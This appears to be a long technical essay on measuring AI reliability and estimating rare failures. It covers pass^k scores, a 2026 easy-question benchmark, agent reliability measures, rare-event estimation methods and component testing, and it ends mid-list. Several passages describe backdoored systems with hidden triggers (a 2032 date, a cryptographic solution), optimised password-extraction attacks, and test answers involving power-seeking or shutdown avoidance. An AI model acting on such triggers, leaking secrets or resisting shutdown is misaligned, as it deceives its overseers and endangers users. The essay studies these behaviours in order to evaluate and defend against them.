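Over 16 runs, pass^k falls to 61 percent. Suppose another model always succeeds on 97 percent of tasks and always fails on the other 3 percent. Its average is the same, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 97 percent. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how much of the failure varies from run to run. A faulty Pentium would have no gap, because it repeats its wrong answers exactly.

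To estimate these scores from *n* runs with *c* successes on each task, *τ-bench* averages the following over tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and five of those leave out the failure. So the estimate of pass^4, the chance that all four runs are right, is 1/3, while the estimate of pass@4, the chance that at least one is right, is 1.

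Strict scores can separate models that look alike on lenient ones. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that on APIFlow-Bench, another benchmark for models that use software tools, scores spanned 7 points when one success in five runs was enough and 44 points when all five runs had to succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures pass^k, the rate of success in all k runs, while altering the inputs and making some tools fail.

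### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that combines repeated runs with small groups of related questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes the benchmark, which is meant to measure how reliably leading models answer questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

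To build "Humanity's First Exam", Google DeepMind started from AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, sorted them into narrow skills and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models, all from the spring of 2026 or earlier, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could answer it without special knowledge, and that a leading model would look absurd if it failed. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family consists of an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four runs, for a total of 16 correct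 answers.

The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single run. Given four tries, they could solve every family. But on average they got only 85.8 percent of families entirely right, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. The weakest model got 18.6 percent.

The family scores would have been much lower if the errors had fallen at random. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single run. Sixteen independent answers at that rate would all be correct only 70 percent of the time, but Astra got 92.4 percent of families entirely right. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families. When Astra fails a family, it gets an average of four or five of the 16 answers wrong, where random errors would give just over one. Because it still answers some questions in those families correctly, a tester who tried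 each question once could easily miss the weakness.

Visual errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the models. The largest types were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent) and miscounted objects (23 percent). Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. However, more than half of the exam's prompts, 316 of 544, include a picture, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

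These figures don't show how often models fail at simple questions in general, because the team kept only questions that some model had already failed. The human raters who checked the questions averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the best models, so people might well miss a standard of 16 correct answers out of 16 too. The standard makes most sense for automated work, where nobody checks each step. If each step succeeds 97 percent of the time, a job with 23 independent steps is more likely to fail than to succeed.

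### Twelve measures for AI agents

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching the web or issuing a refund. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to grade agents on more than how often they succeed. Their 12 measures cover four areas. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar actions and at similar cost. Robustness is whether an agent copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and broken tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

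Unlike pass^k, their measure of consistent results rewards repeated failure as much as repeated success. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of its runs, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. A broken mechanism that fails every time would therefore get full marks.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. (Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24 airline tasks.) Each agent attempted each task five times. In other runs, the team rephrased the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the tools' data, or made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

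Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Their stated confidence came closer to their success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which tasks they had failed. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

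Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent would still get a good average. But the overall score still averages the other three headings, so readers have to check the separate measures to find a specific weakness. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and relied on another model to judge the rule-breaking. The newest models it tested were a generation old by December 2026.

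How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. *Key Findings*, on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard website, suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output a person reviews. An agent that works alone would be unacceptable if it failed unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks.

### Small groups and unknown causes

Splitting a score by subgroup leaves fewer test cases for each one, which makes each subgroup's score less certain. The hip fracture data contained only 38 subtle fractures, of which the network missed about four, so its true detection rate for subtle fractures could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 96 percent. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, average accuracy with ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.2 points for both birds and faces. The standard deviation for the worst group was 1.9 points for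 birds and 3.7 for faces.

Picking out the worst of many groups makes the problem worse. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 2 percent in each of 100 groups, and a tester tries 50 inputs from each. There is an 83 percent chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 8 percent or more. The tester would need fresh data from that group to find out whether the weakness was real.

Rarely used mechanisms are the hardest to test. The rarest of the 10,000 mechanisms in the earlier example served one input in about 98,000, so collecting 100 of its inputs at random would take nearly 10 million tests. Writing inputs that use the mechanism would take far fewer tests, but the tester would have to know what the mechanism does. If no failure has appeared, testers can only try to extrapolate from the results they have.

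Even a large and reliable gap between groups does not show which part is broken. The chest X-ray network may have had no working mechanism for recognising a collapsed lung without a drain, or it may have had one that the evidence from drains usually outweighed. Groups also overlap, so *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of networks that classify patches of mammograms, allowed for the links between race, age, breast density and the type of abnormality. The networks were still more likely to miss an abnormality when the patch showed architectural distortion, in which the normal pattern of breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. Race and density showed no significant link with misses, though density did affect false alarms. These results help a hospital decide which scans to check again, but they don't show an engineer which part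 of the network to repair.

A broken mechanism can also go undetected in every subgroup score. If the neuron for Colorado and tornadoes worked only for Colorado, its failures on tornadoes might be scattered across weather reports, insurance claims and children's stories. Each group could still score well, and only a test of the neuron on tornadoes would show that it failed on them every time.

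## The case for estimating the probability of rare failures

Random tests and subgroup scores are unlikely to reveal a failure as rare as the hospital program's one-in-a-million overdose unless somebody has already thought of it. Researchers who hold the third view think testers should still estimate the probability of such failures, using more than a count of the failures they have seen.

Counting failures to estimate a small probability takes too many tests. If a failure has probability *p*, a tester needs about 1/*p* tests to see it once, and about 100/*p* to estimate its probability to within roughly 10 percent. With far fewer than 1/*p* tests, the count is nearly always zero. A count of zero puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from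 one of 10⁻²⁰.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. That probability can be above zero even if every answer so far has been harmless. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it picked words partly at random and had 10,000 tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

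Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that no test has produced:

1. Measure the failure probability *p* of each of *m* test queries.
2. Turn each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as *p* rises and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the share *S* of all queries that would score higher, using its rank. The highest of *m* scores gets a share of about 1/*m*, the next highest 2/*m*, and so on.
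4. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, to those ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, which gives the score to expect from the riskiest of *n* queries:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of queries have failure probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the queries are ten times rarer. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then fail about 0.2 percent of the time, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5 percent. The tester can make these estimates from 1,000 queries, even if the worst of them fails only once in 10,000 tries.

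The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel, log *S* is nearly a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel shape here, but they don't check for it separately in each forecast.

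Risk can also build up without any especially dangerous query. If users send *n* queries with failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance, by drawing each query's failure probability *p*ᵢ from the measured scores and the extended line.

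To test the method, the researchers had one of Anthropic's Claude models write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without repeated sampling. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line method.

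Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. If the 72 percent and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Occasional errors that large are a weakness in a method for finding rare disasters.

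In another experiment, a Claude model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, and some of the answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when the test has never pushed the probability of the bad answer above one half. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

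The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue to billions of queries, but checking this is impractical. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers search for queries that cause failures.

### When the tail leaves the line

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how such a prediction can fail, which Anthropic may not have intended. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, and shallow readings don't reveal it.

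In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out where the forecast's errors come from. For a large test set,

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx \text{rank term} + \text{curvature term} - \text{occupancy term}$$

The rank term comes from chance in sampling. The ten riskiest test queries may be riskier or safer than usual, and extending the line magnifies the difference. With the usual settings, this makes forecasts too high on average. The curvature term comes from extending a straight line when the tail bends. The forecast is too low if scores climb faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if they climb more slowly.

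The occupancy term appears when users send a rare, risky kind of query that the test set happens to lack. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, so the forecast is too low, perhaps by a lot.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of another 2,050, a deployment only about eight times the size of the test. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

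To fix this, they change the model so that the same simple forecast works. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment. They make the forecast from the small set, measure its error on the large one, and adjust the model to reduce that error. This training can also reduce the error by making the model worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To prevent this, they normally block any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score, or penalise rises above the original score.

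One test of this method used a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was a specially optimised attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. Training with the method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, which was no better than ordinary training to avoid the traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

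The password result is impressive, but the training sets contained the optimised attacks. The method trains a model to fail predictably on rare kinds of prompt that its developers can already produce in large numbers. It gives no assurance about kinds missing from both training and the test.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling replaces the system under test with one that fails more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose the original model gives answer *x* to some prompt with probability *p*(*x*), and an altered model gives it with probability *q*(*x*). Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The tester draws *k* answers from the altered model and calculates

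$$P(\text{harm}) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Each harmful answer gets a weight of one divided by how many times more likely the altered model was to give it than the original model. If the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in five, then 500 answers from the altered model will include about 100 harmful ones, with an average weight of 1/2,000. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing that by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. The same number of answers from the original model would have a 95 percent chance of including no harmful ones.

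Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering. They take the average difference between the original model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate varies widely, so they mix the two models' word probabilities and switch back to the original after the first part of the answer. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

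On the 313 harmful requests, importance sampling estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an exact figure for one wording is a poor guide to what users will encounter. But when they made such estimates for a whole set of queries and applied extreme value theory, they could predict both the average and the worst risk on queries they hadn't tested.

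The formula gives the right answer on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. In practice, the altered model must also produce the important ones reasonably often. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with probability one in a million. The altered model fails the first way 10 percent of the time but the second way only once in a billion. A thousand samples would contain about 100 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second, so the estimate would stay near one in a million, half the true figure. In about one in a million such experiments, a failure of the second kind would appear with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate would jump to about 1. The average over many experiments is correct only because it includes these rare results, which almost no tester would see.

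Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their altered model is a copy of the original with slightly different weights, trained to produce the rare event and penalised for drifting too far from the original. The training doesn't need examples of the event, so unlike steering, it can be used when nobody has seen a failure. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The easiest events to check were whether certain words or word fragments appeared in the output. For those with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The models had at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and an agent's decision to delete a database would be much harder to define and check.

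A developer who has a less safe version of a model can also blend the two versions in varying proportions. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mixed the word probabilities of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version whose ability to refuse had been disabled. As they added more of the original model, the logarithm of the rate at which the blends complied with harmful requests fell roughly in a straight line. Extending that line to the original model identified requests it would sometimes comply with, using up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling. The method also outperformed importance sampling, although the version of importance sampling they tested drew answers directly from the unsafe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use. They say that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

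Schwarzer and Niekum object to importance sampling on practical grounds because it deliberately causes many severe failures. That is tolerable when the failure is a paragraph of text, but an agent with access to real accounts could do real damage during the test.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If each event $F_j$ can happen only when the one before it does, and the last of them is the failure *F*, then

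$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Imagine a tester who wants to know how often a chatbot's answers run past 8,000 words. She sends it 200 random prompts and finds that the longest 20 answers, a tenth of the total, all exceed 500 words. Starting from each of those 20 prompts, she makes nine small random changes in a row, in a way that preserves the original mix of prompts. Whenever a change brings the answer down to 500 words or fewer, she goes back to the previous prompt and counts it again. This gives her 200 prompts with answers over 500 words, and a tenth of those answers exceed 2,000 words. She repeats the process from that tenth, and 20 of the next 200 answers exceed 8,000. The estimate is

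$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one prompt in 1,000. She needed 560 answers, and the same number from random prompts would have had a 57 percent chance of including no failures. The advantage grows quickly as failures get rarer, because each extra factor of ten costs only another 180 answers. Six stages would reach a one-in-a-million failure with 1,100.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a system called RareTrap on this principle. Small random changes are easy to make to numbers but hard to make to text. RareTrap therefore starts from a short list of random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into a series of points in the space where a separate language model represents words. It takes the nearest word or word fragment to each point and sends the resulting prompt to the model under test. If *N* is the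 number of prompts at each stage, $p_0$ the share that it keeps, and $n_F$ the number that reach the failure in the last of *m* stages, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}(F) = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}$$

RareTrap needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers or get stuck repeating themselves. They report that it induced such behaviour in ten open models, and very long answers in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the estimated probabilities apply to RareTrap's artificial prompts, which may not resemble anything a user would type, and they vary a lot with the model that supplies the word space. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world failure rates. The probabilities are better suited to comparing two models on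 the same prompts.

The method also needs a measure that rises as a case gets closer to failure. Length is ideal because a 2,000-word answer is a step towards an 8,000-word one. The Pentium's division bug offers almost no such measure, because a quotient is correct until the chip reaches a bad table entry. A tester who knew about the bad entries could count how many of the dangerous bits a divisor had, but would no longer need to search for the bug. Yang and colleagues note that the ideal measure for a language model would be the probability that the answer so far will end in failure. Before the first word, that probability is what the tester is trying to estimate.

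Small changes can also leave a search stuck near the first failures it finds. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which borrows related techniques from physics, reports using 8 million generated texts to study outputs estimated to occur once in 100 trillion. When Yang and colleagues tried that method on events whose probabilities they had verified, it found none of those rarer than about one in 100,000. The two tests used different events, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, though nobody can check an estimate of one in 100 trillion by counting.

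### Estimating from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of a failure from a network's internal structure, without having to find an input that causes it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions at once, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. If each holds on one input in a million, the probability of disaster is

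$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see all three conditions occur together. ARC estimates that measuring each condition separately takes about 3 million runs, though a careful tester would want perhaps ten times as many, since a million runs produce only about one example of each condition. This method assumes that the conditions are independent. If one fault caused all three, the true probability would be a trillion times higher than the estimate.

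Wu and Hilton tested an early version of this idea. They fed language models with one, two and four layers random strings from eight distributions, such as fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model predicting one particular word or symbol next. They found the true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on about 4.3 billion strings per distribution, and then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

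The paper's best structural method records the model's final internal activations on random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find inputs likely to produce the chosen symbol.

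Wu and Hilton argue that importance sampling can't always be the best method, because it has to find at least one input that causes the failure. For example, a program might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code used in cryptography. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular code, but anyone can estimate the probability of that code as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. A network that fails only when its input contains a secret trigger might be similar. In their experiments, though, importance sampling worked well.

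ARC has since organised its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle. Let *M* be the output of a network on a random input, and suppose a tester can afford 1/ε² runs. ARC conjectures that for every network there is a short explanation of its structure, and that an estimator given this explanation can produce an estimate *G* of the average output, in about the time those runs would take, with

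$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of plain sampling. ARC's full version averages over many related questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, it may never assume that the network behaves on unseen inputs as it does on seen ones. If it checks 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs, the output is 1 each time, and there is no other reason to expect a 1, it should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas plain sampling would estimate 1.

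Matching sampling would not be enough to estimate rare failures. If a failure is much rarer than one in 1/ε² runs, an estimator that always answers zero already satisfies the inequality. ARC hopes that a method that can match sampling on every network, including the most random, will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

So far the successes are on random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the average output of simple layered networks with random weights, without running them. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling. *Competing with sampling* reported only partial progress on trained networks, using networks with two layers and only one of them trained.

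### Could such estimates ever be good enough?

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) concedes that accurate estimates are probably impossible in general. The problem is at least NP-hard, which means a fast general solution would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Imagine an AI system that causes a disaster whenever its input solves a particular logic puzzle. The puzzle has 100 clauses, each of which rules out one of the eight possible settings of three true-or-false variables. If we treat the clauses as independent, a random input solves the puzzle with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This is the right average for puzzles chosen at random, but it could be badly wrong for any one puzzle, and checking whether a given puzzle has any solution may take impossibly long.

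ARC replies that an estimate only has to be good enough to distinguish a system that sometimes deliberately causes harm from one that doesn't. If training had picked a puzzle with unusually many solutions, the information behind that choice must have existed during training. A second process running alongside training could record it using a similar amount of compute. The argument is ingenious, but it shows only that the information exists at some point, not how anyone would recognise it.

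Estimators can also go wrong on easy cases. ARC gives the example of a network that calculates some complicated yes-or-no function of its input, calculates it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time would treat the two results as separate coin tosses and estimate that they agree half the time.

In a personal account of ARC's research from 2026, one of its researchers says the current plan is to watch a network during training, turn the structure that appears into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to calculate the probability of catastrophe, and train the network to lower that probability. The plan starts during training because it could in theory be impractical to work out how a network functions from its finished weights alone. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand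 a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it, and says that continued failure to do so would be a "huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining which outcomes should count as catastrophes. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher explains why they became sceptical of the whole approach after a little more than a year there.

### A broken mechanism that no test reaches

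The four methods make different assumptions about where inputs come from and what the tail looks like:

| Method | Inputs | Assumption about the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | The test and later use draw on the same distribution | The riskiest test queries lie on a line that continues to rarer ones |
| Importance sampling of answers | One known prompt at a time | The altered model reaches every important way of failing |
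| Subset simulation | A distribution that the tester can sample and vary in small steps | Some measure rises step by step towards the failure |
| Estimation from structure | A distribution that someone can describe mathematically | No fixed shape, but the estimator must know which parts of the network depend on each other |

Two copies of a chatbot might differ in only one mechanism, which one query in 100,000 needs. It works in the first copy and is broken in the second. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of including none that need it, in which case both copies get the same scores and extreme-value forecasting gives the same forecast for both. In the earlier example, that forecast was a 1.7 percent chance of failure for the riskiest of 100,000 queries, but in the broken copy, a query that needs the mechanism always fails. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the two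 sets of data are identical.

Extrapolation works when rare failures are extreme versions of something the test measured. For instance, many attempts to trick a chatbot may strain the same refusal mechanism, and the scores then show how close it is to failing. A broken mechanism separate from what the test measured doesn't affect the scores. On a faulty Pentium, a given division either always fails or never does, so a test that missed the bug would give every division it tried a failure probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the forecaster would have no scores to fit.

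Importance sampling of answers doesn't help if none of the chosen prompts needs the broken mechanism. Subset simulation could find the mechanism, but only if the answers get noticeably worse as the prompts get closer to using it. Because the two copies have different weights, estimation from structure could in principle distinguish them without running them on an input that needs the mechanism. It is the only one of the four methods that could, but it is also the furthest from working on a real chatbot.

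To improve the chances of finding a rare failure, ARC suggests adding noise to ordinary inputs, or having other AI systems generate realistic dangerous ones, and then estimating the probability of failure over this wider distribution. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a system that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This method might catch it, because testers can write prompts that mention 2032. But ARC also considers a system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it expects somebody to solve one day. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't write a prompt containing the solution, and random noise has almost no chance of producing one.

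## The case for testing each component

Extreme-value forecasting can't distinguish two chatbots that differ only in one broken, rarely used mechanism. Supporters of the fourth view would work out which inputs need that mechanism, write a hundred of them, and count how many the chatbot gets wrong, rather than wait for a random query to reach it. A hundred inputs are enough for a useful estimate whether users need the mechanism once in ten queries or once in ten million.

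Engineers who look after emergency equipment have worked this way for decades.

### Equipment that waits until someone needs it

A hospital's emergency generator is off nearly all the time. If its fuel line blocks in March, nothing looks wrong until the mains fail in October. If the mains fail for one hour a year, a hospital with a generator that doesn't work still has electricity 99.99 percent of the time, so the average supply shows almost nothing about whether the generator works.

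Reliability engineers measure a standby machine's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Multiplying this by the number of demands per year gives the expected number of failures per year, just as multiplying a mechanism's conditional error *e* by its frequency of use *p* gives its share of the average error. Engineers keep the two factors separate because a hospital can repair its backup generator but can't control how often the mains power fails.

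They keep the probability low with proof tests, which means starting the generator on a schedule and repairing it if it doesn't run. Suppose that hidden faults arrive at a constant rate λ, that a test every *T* years finds any fault, and that the repair is immediate. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the generator is broken is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, or about λ*t* while that is small. Its average between tests is

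$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt \;\approx\; \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a hidden fault appears once in five years on average, the failure rate λ is 0.2 per year. With monthly tests, the probability that the generator fails when needed is 0.2 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.8 percent. With yearly tests, it is about 10 percent.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, but real tests often miss some. Suppose the hospital starts the engine every month but never connects it to the building, and that a tenth of the faults appear only under load. Those faults accumulate at 0.02 per year. Over ten years, they alone make the average probability of failure about 10 percent, more than ten times the figure the formula gives for monthly tests. Testing part of a neural network with artificial inputs has the same problem if the inputs leave out whatever makes the part fail in real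 use.

Unlike physical equipment, a trained network doesn't wear out, so a mechanism that works today will work next year if nobody changes the network. A developer can therefore test each version thoroughly once instead of testing it every month, but has to repeat the test after every round of training, since training can break a mechanism that used to work.

### Structural coverage in aviation software

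Aircraft software has many parts that almost never run, such as the code for an engine fire. DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for such software, requires developers to show how much of the program their tests have exercised, a measure called structural coverage. The requirement gets stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. If a failure would be major but survivable, the tests must run every statement. At the next level up, they must also make every decision come out both ways. If a failure could destroy the aircraft, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

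For example, suppose a program lets the spoilers on the wings open only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and at least one of two wheels is turning. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Weight on wheels | Left wheel turning | Right wheel turning | Spoilers may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
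| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the weight, the first and third differ only in the left wheel, and the last two differ only in the right wheel. The answer changes within each pair. The requirement is the same regardless of how often any of these situations occurs in flight.

Engineers write these tests from the requirements, which state what the program should do, rather than from the code. They then measure which code the tests missed and must explain each gap. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose and should be removed. This process can't find code that somebody forgot to write, because the measurement only covers code that exists.

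Testing each component also depends on what the engineers count as a component. A program that looked up quotient digits in a table, as the Pentium did, might do so in a single statement, and one division would cover that statement. Testers would have to count each table entry as a component to see that most of their tests never used the five bad ones.

### Neuron coverage and why it failed

A neural network is an extreme case of the lookup problem. Its code is mostly a short series of multiplications and additions that all run on every input, and everything it has learned is stored in its numerical weights. In 2017, Kexin Pei and three colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. They reported that ten random inputs could run all of a network's code while activating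 at most about a third of its neurons. Their system, DeepXplore, altered images to make several networks disagree about them and to activate more neurons, and it found thousands of errors.

That didn't show that coverage helped find the errors, since looking for disagreements between networks is a good way to find mistakes by itself. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues compared sets of natural images and found no strong link between a set's coverage and how many of its images the network got wrong. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2020 by adding a reward for coverage to standard methods of attacking networks. Higher coverage led to fewer defects found, less natural inputs, and wrong answers concentrated in a few classes.

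I think this evidence is convincing against neuron coverage but weaker against the idea of testing every part. A neuron counts as covered once any input pushes it above the threshold, even if the input didn't need it or the network's answer was wrong. The first mention of Denver would cover the neuron that is used mainly for Colorado and rarely for tornadoes, even if no test involved tornadoes. An aviation test comes with a requirement that states the correct result, and neuron coverage left that requirement out.

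### A report on each feature

To put the missing half back, a tester needs to know two things about each input: whether it needs a given feature, and whether the component that carries the feature was active. The first has to come from somewhere other than the network, such as a person's labels. The tester can then report four numbers for each feature:

- **Activation frequency:** the share of all inputs on which the component is active.
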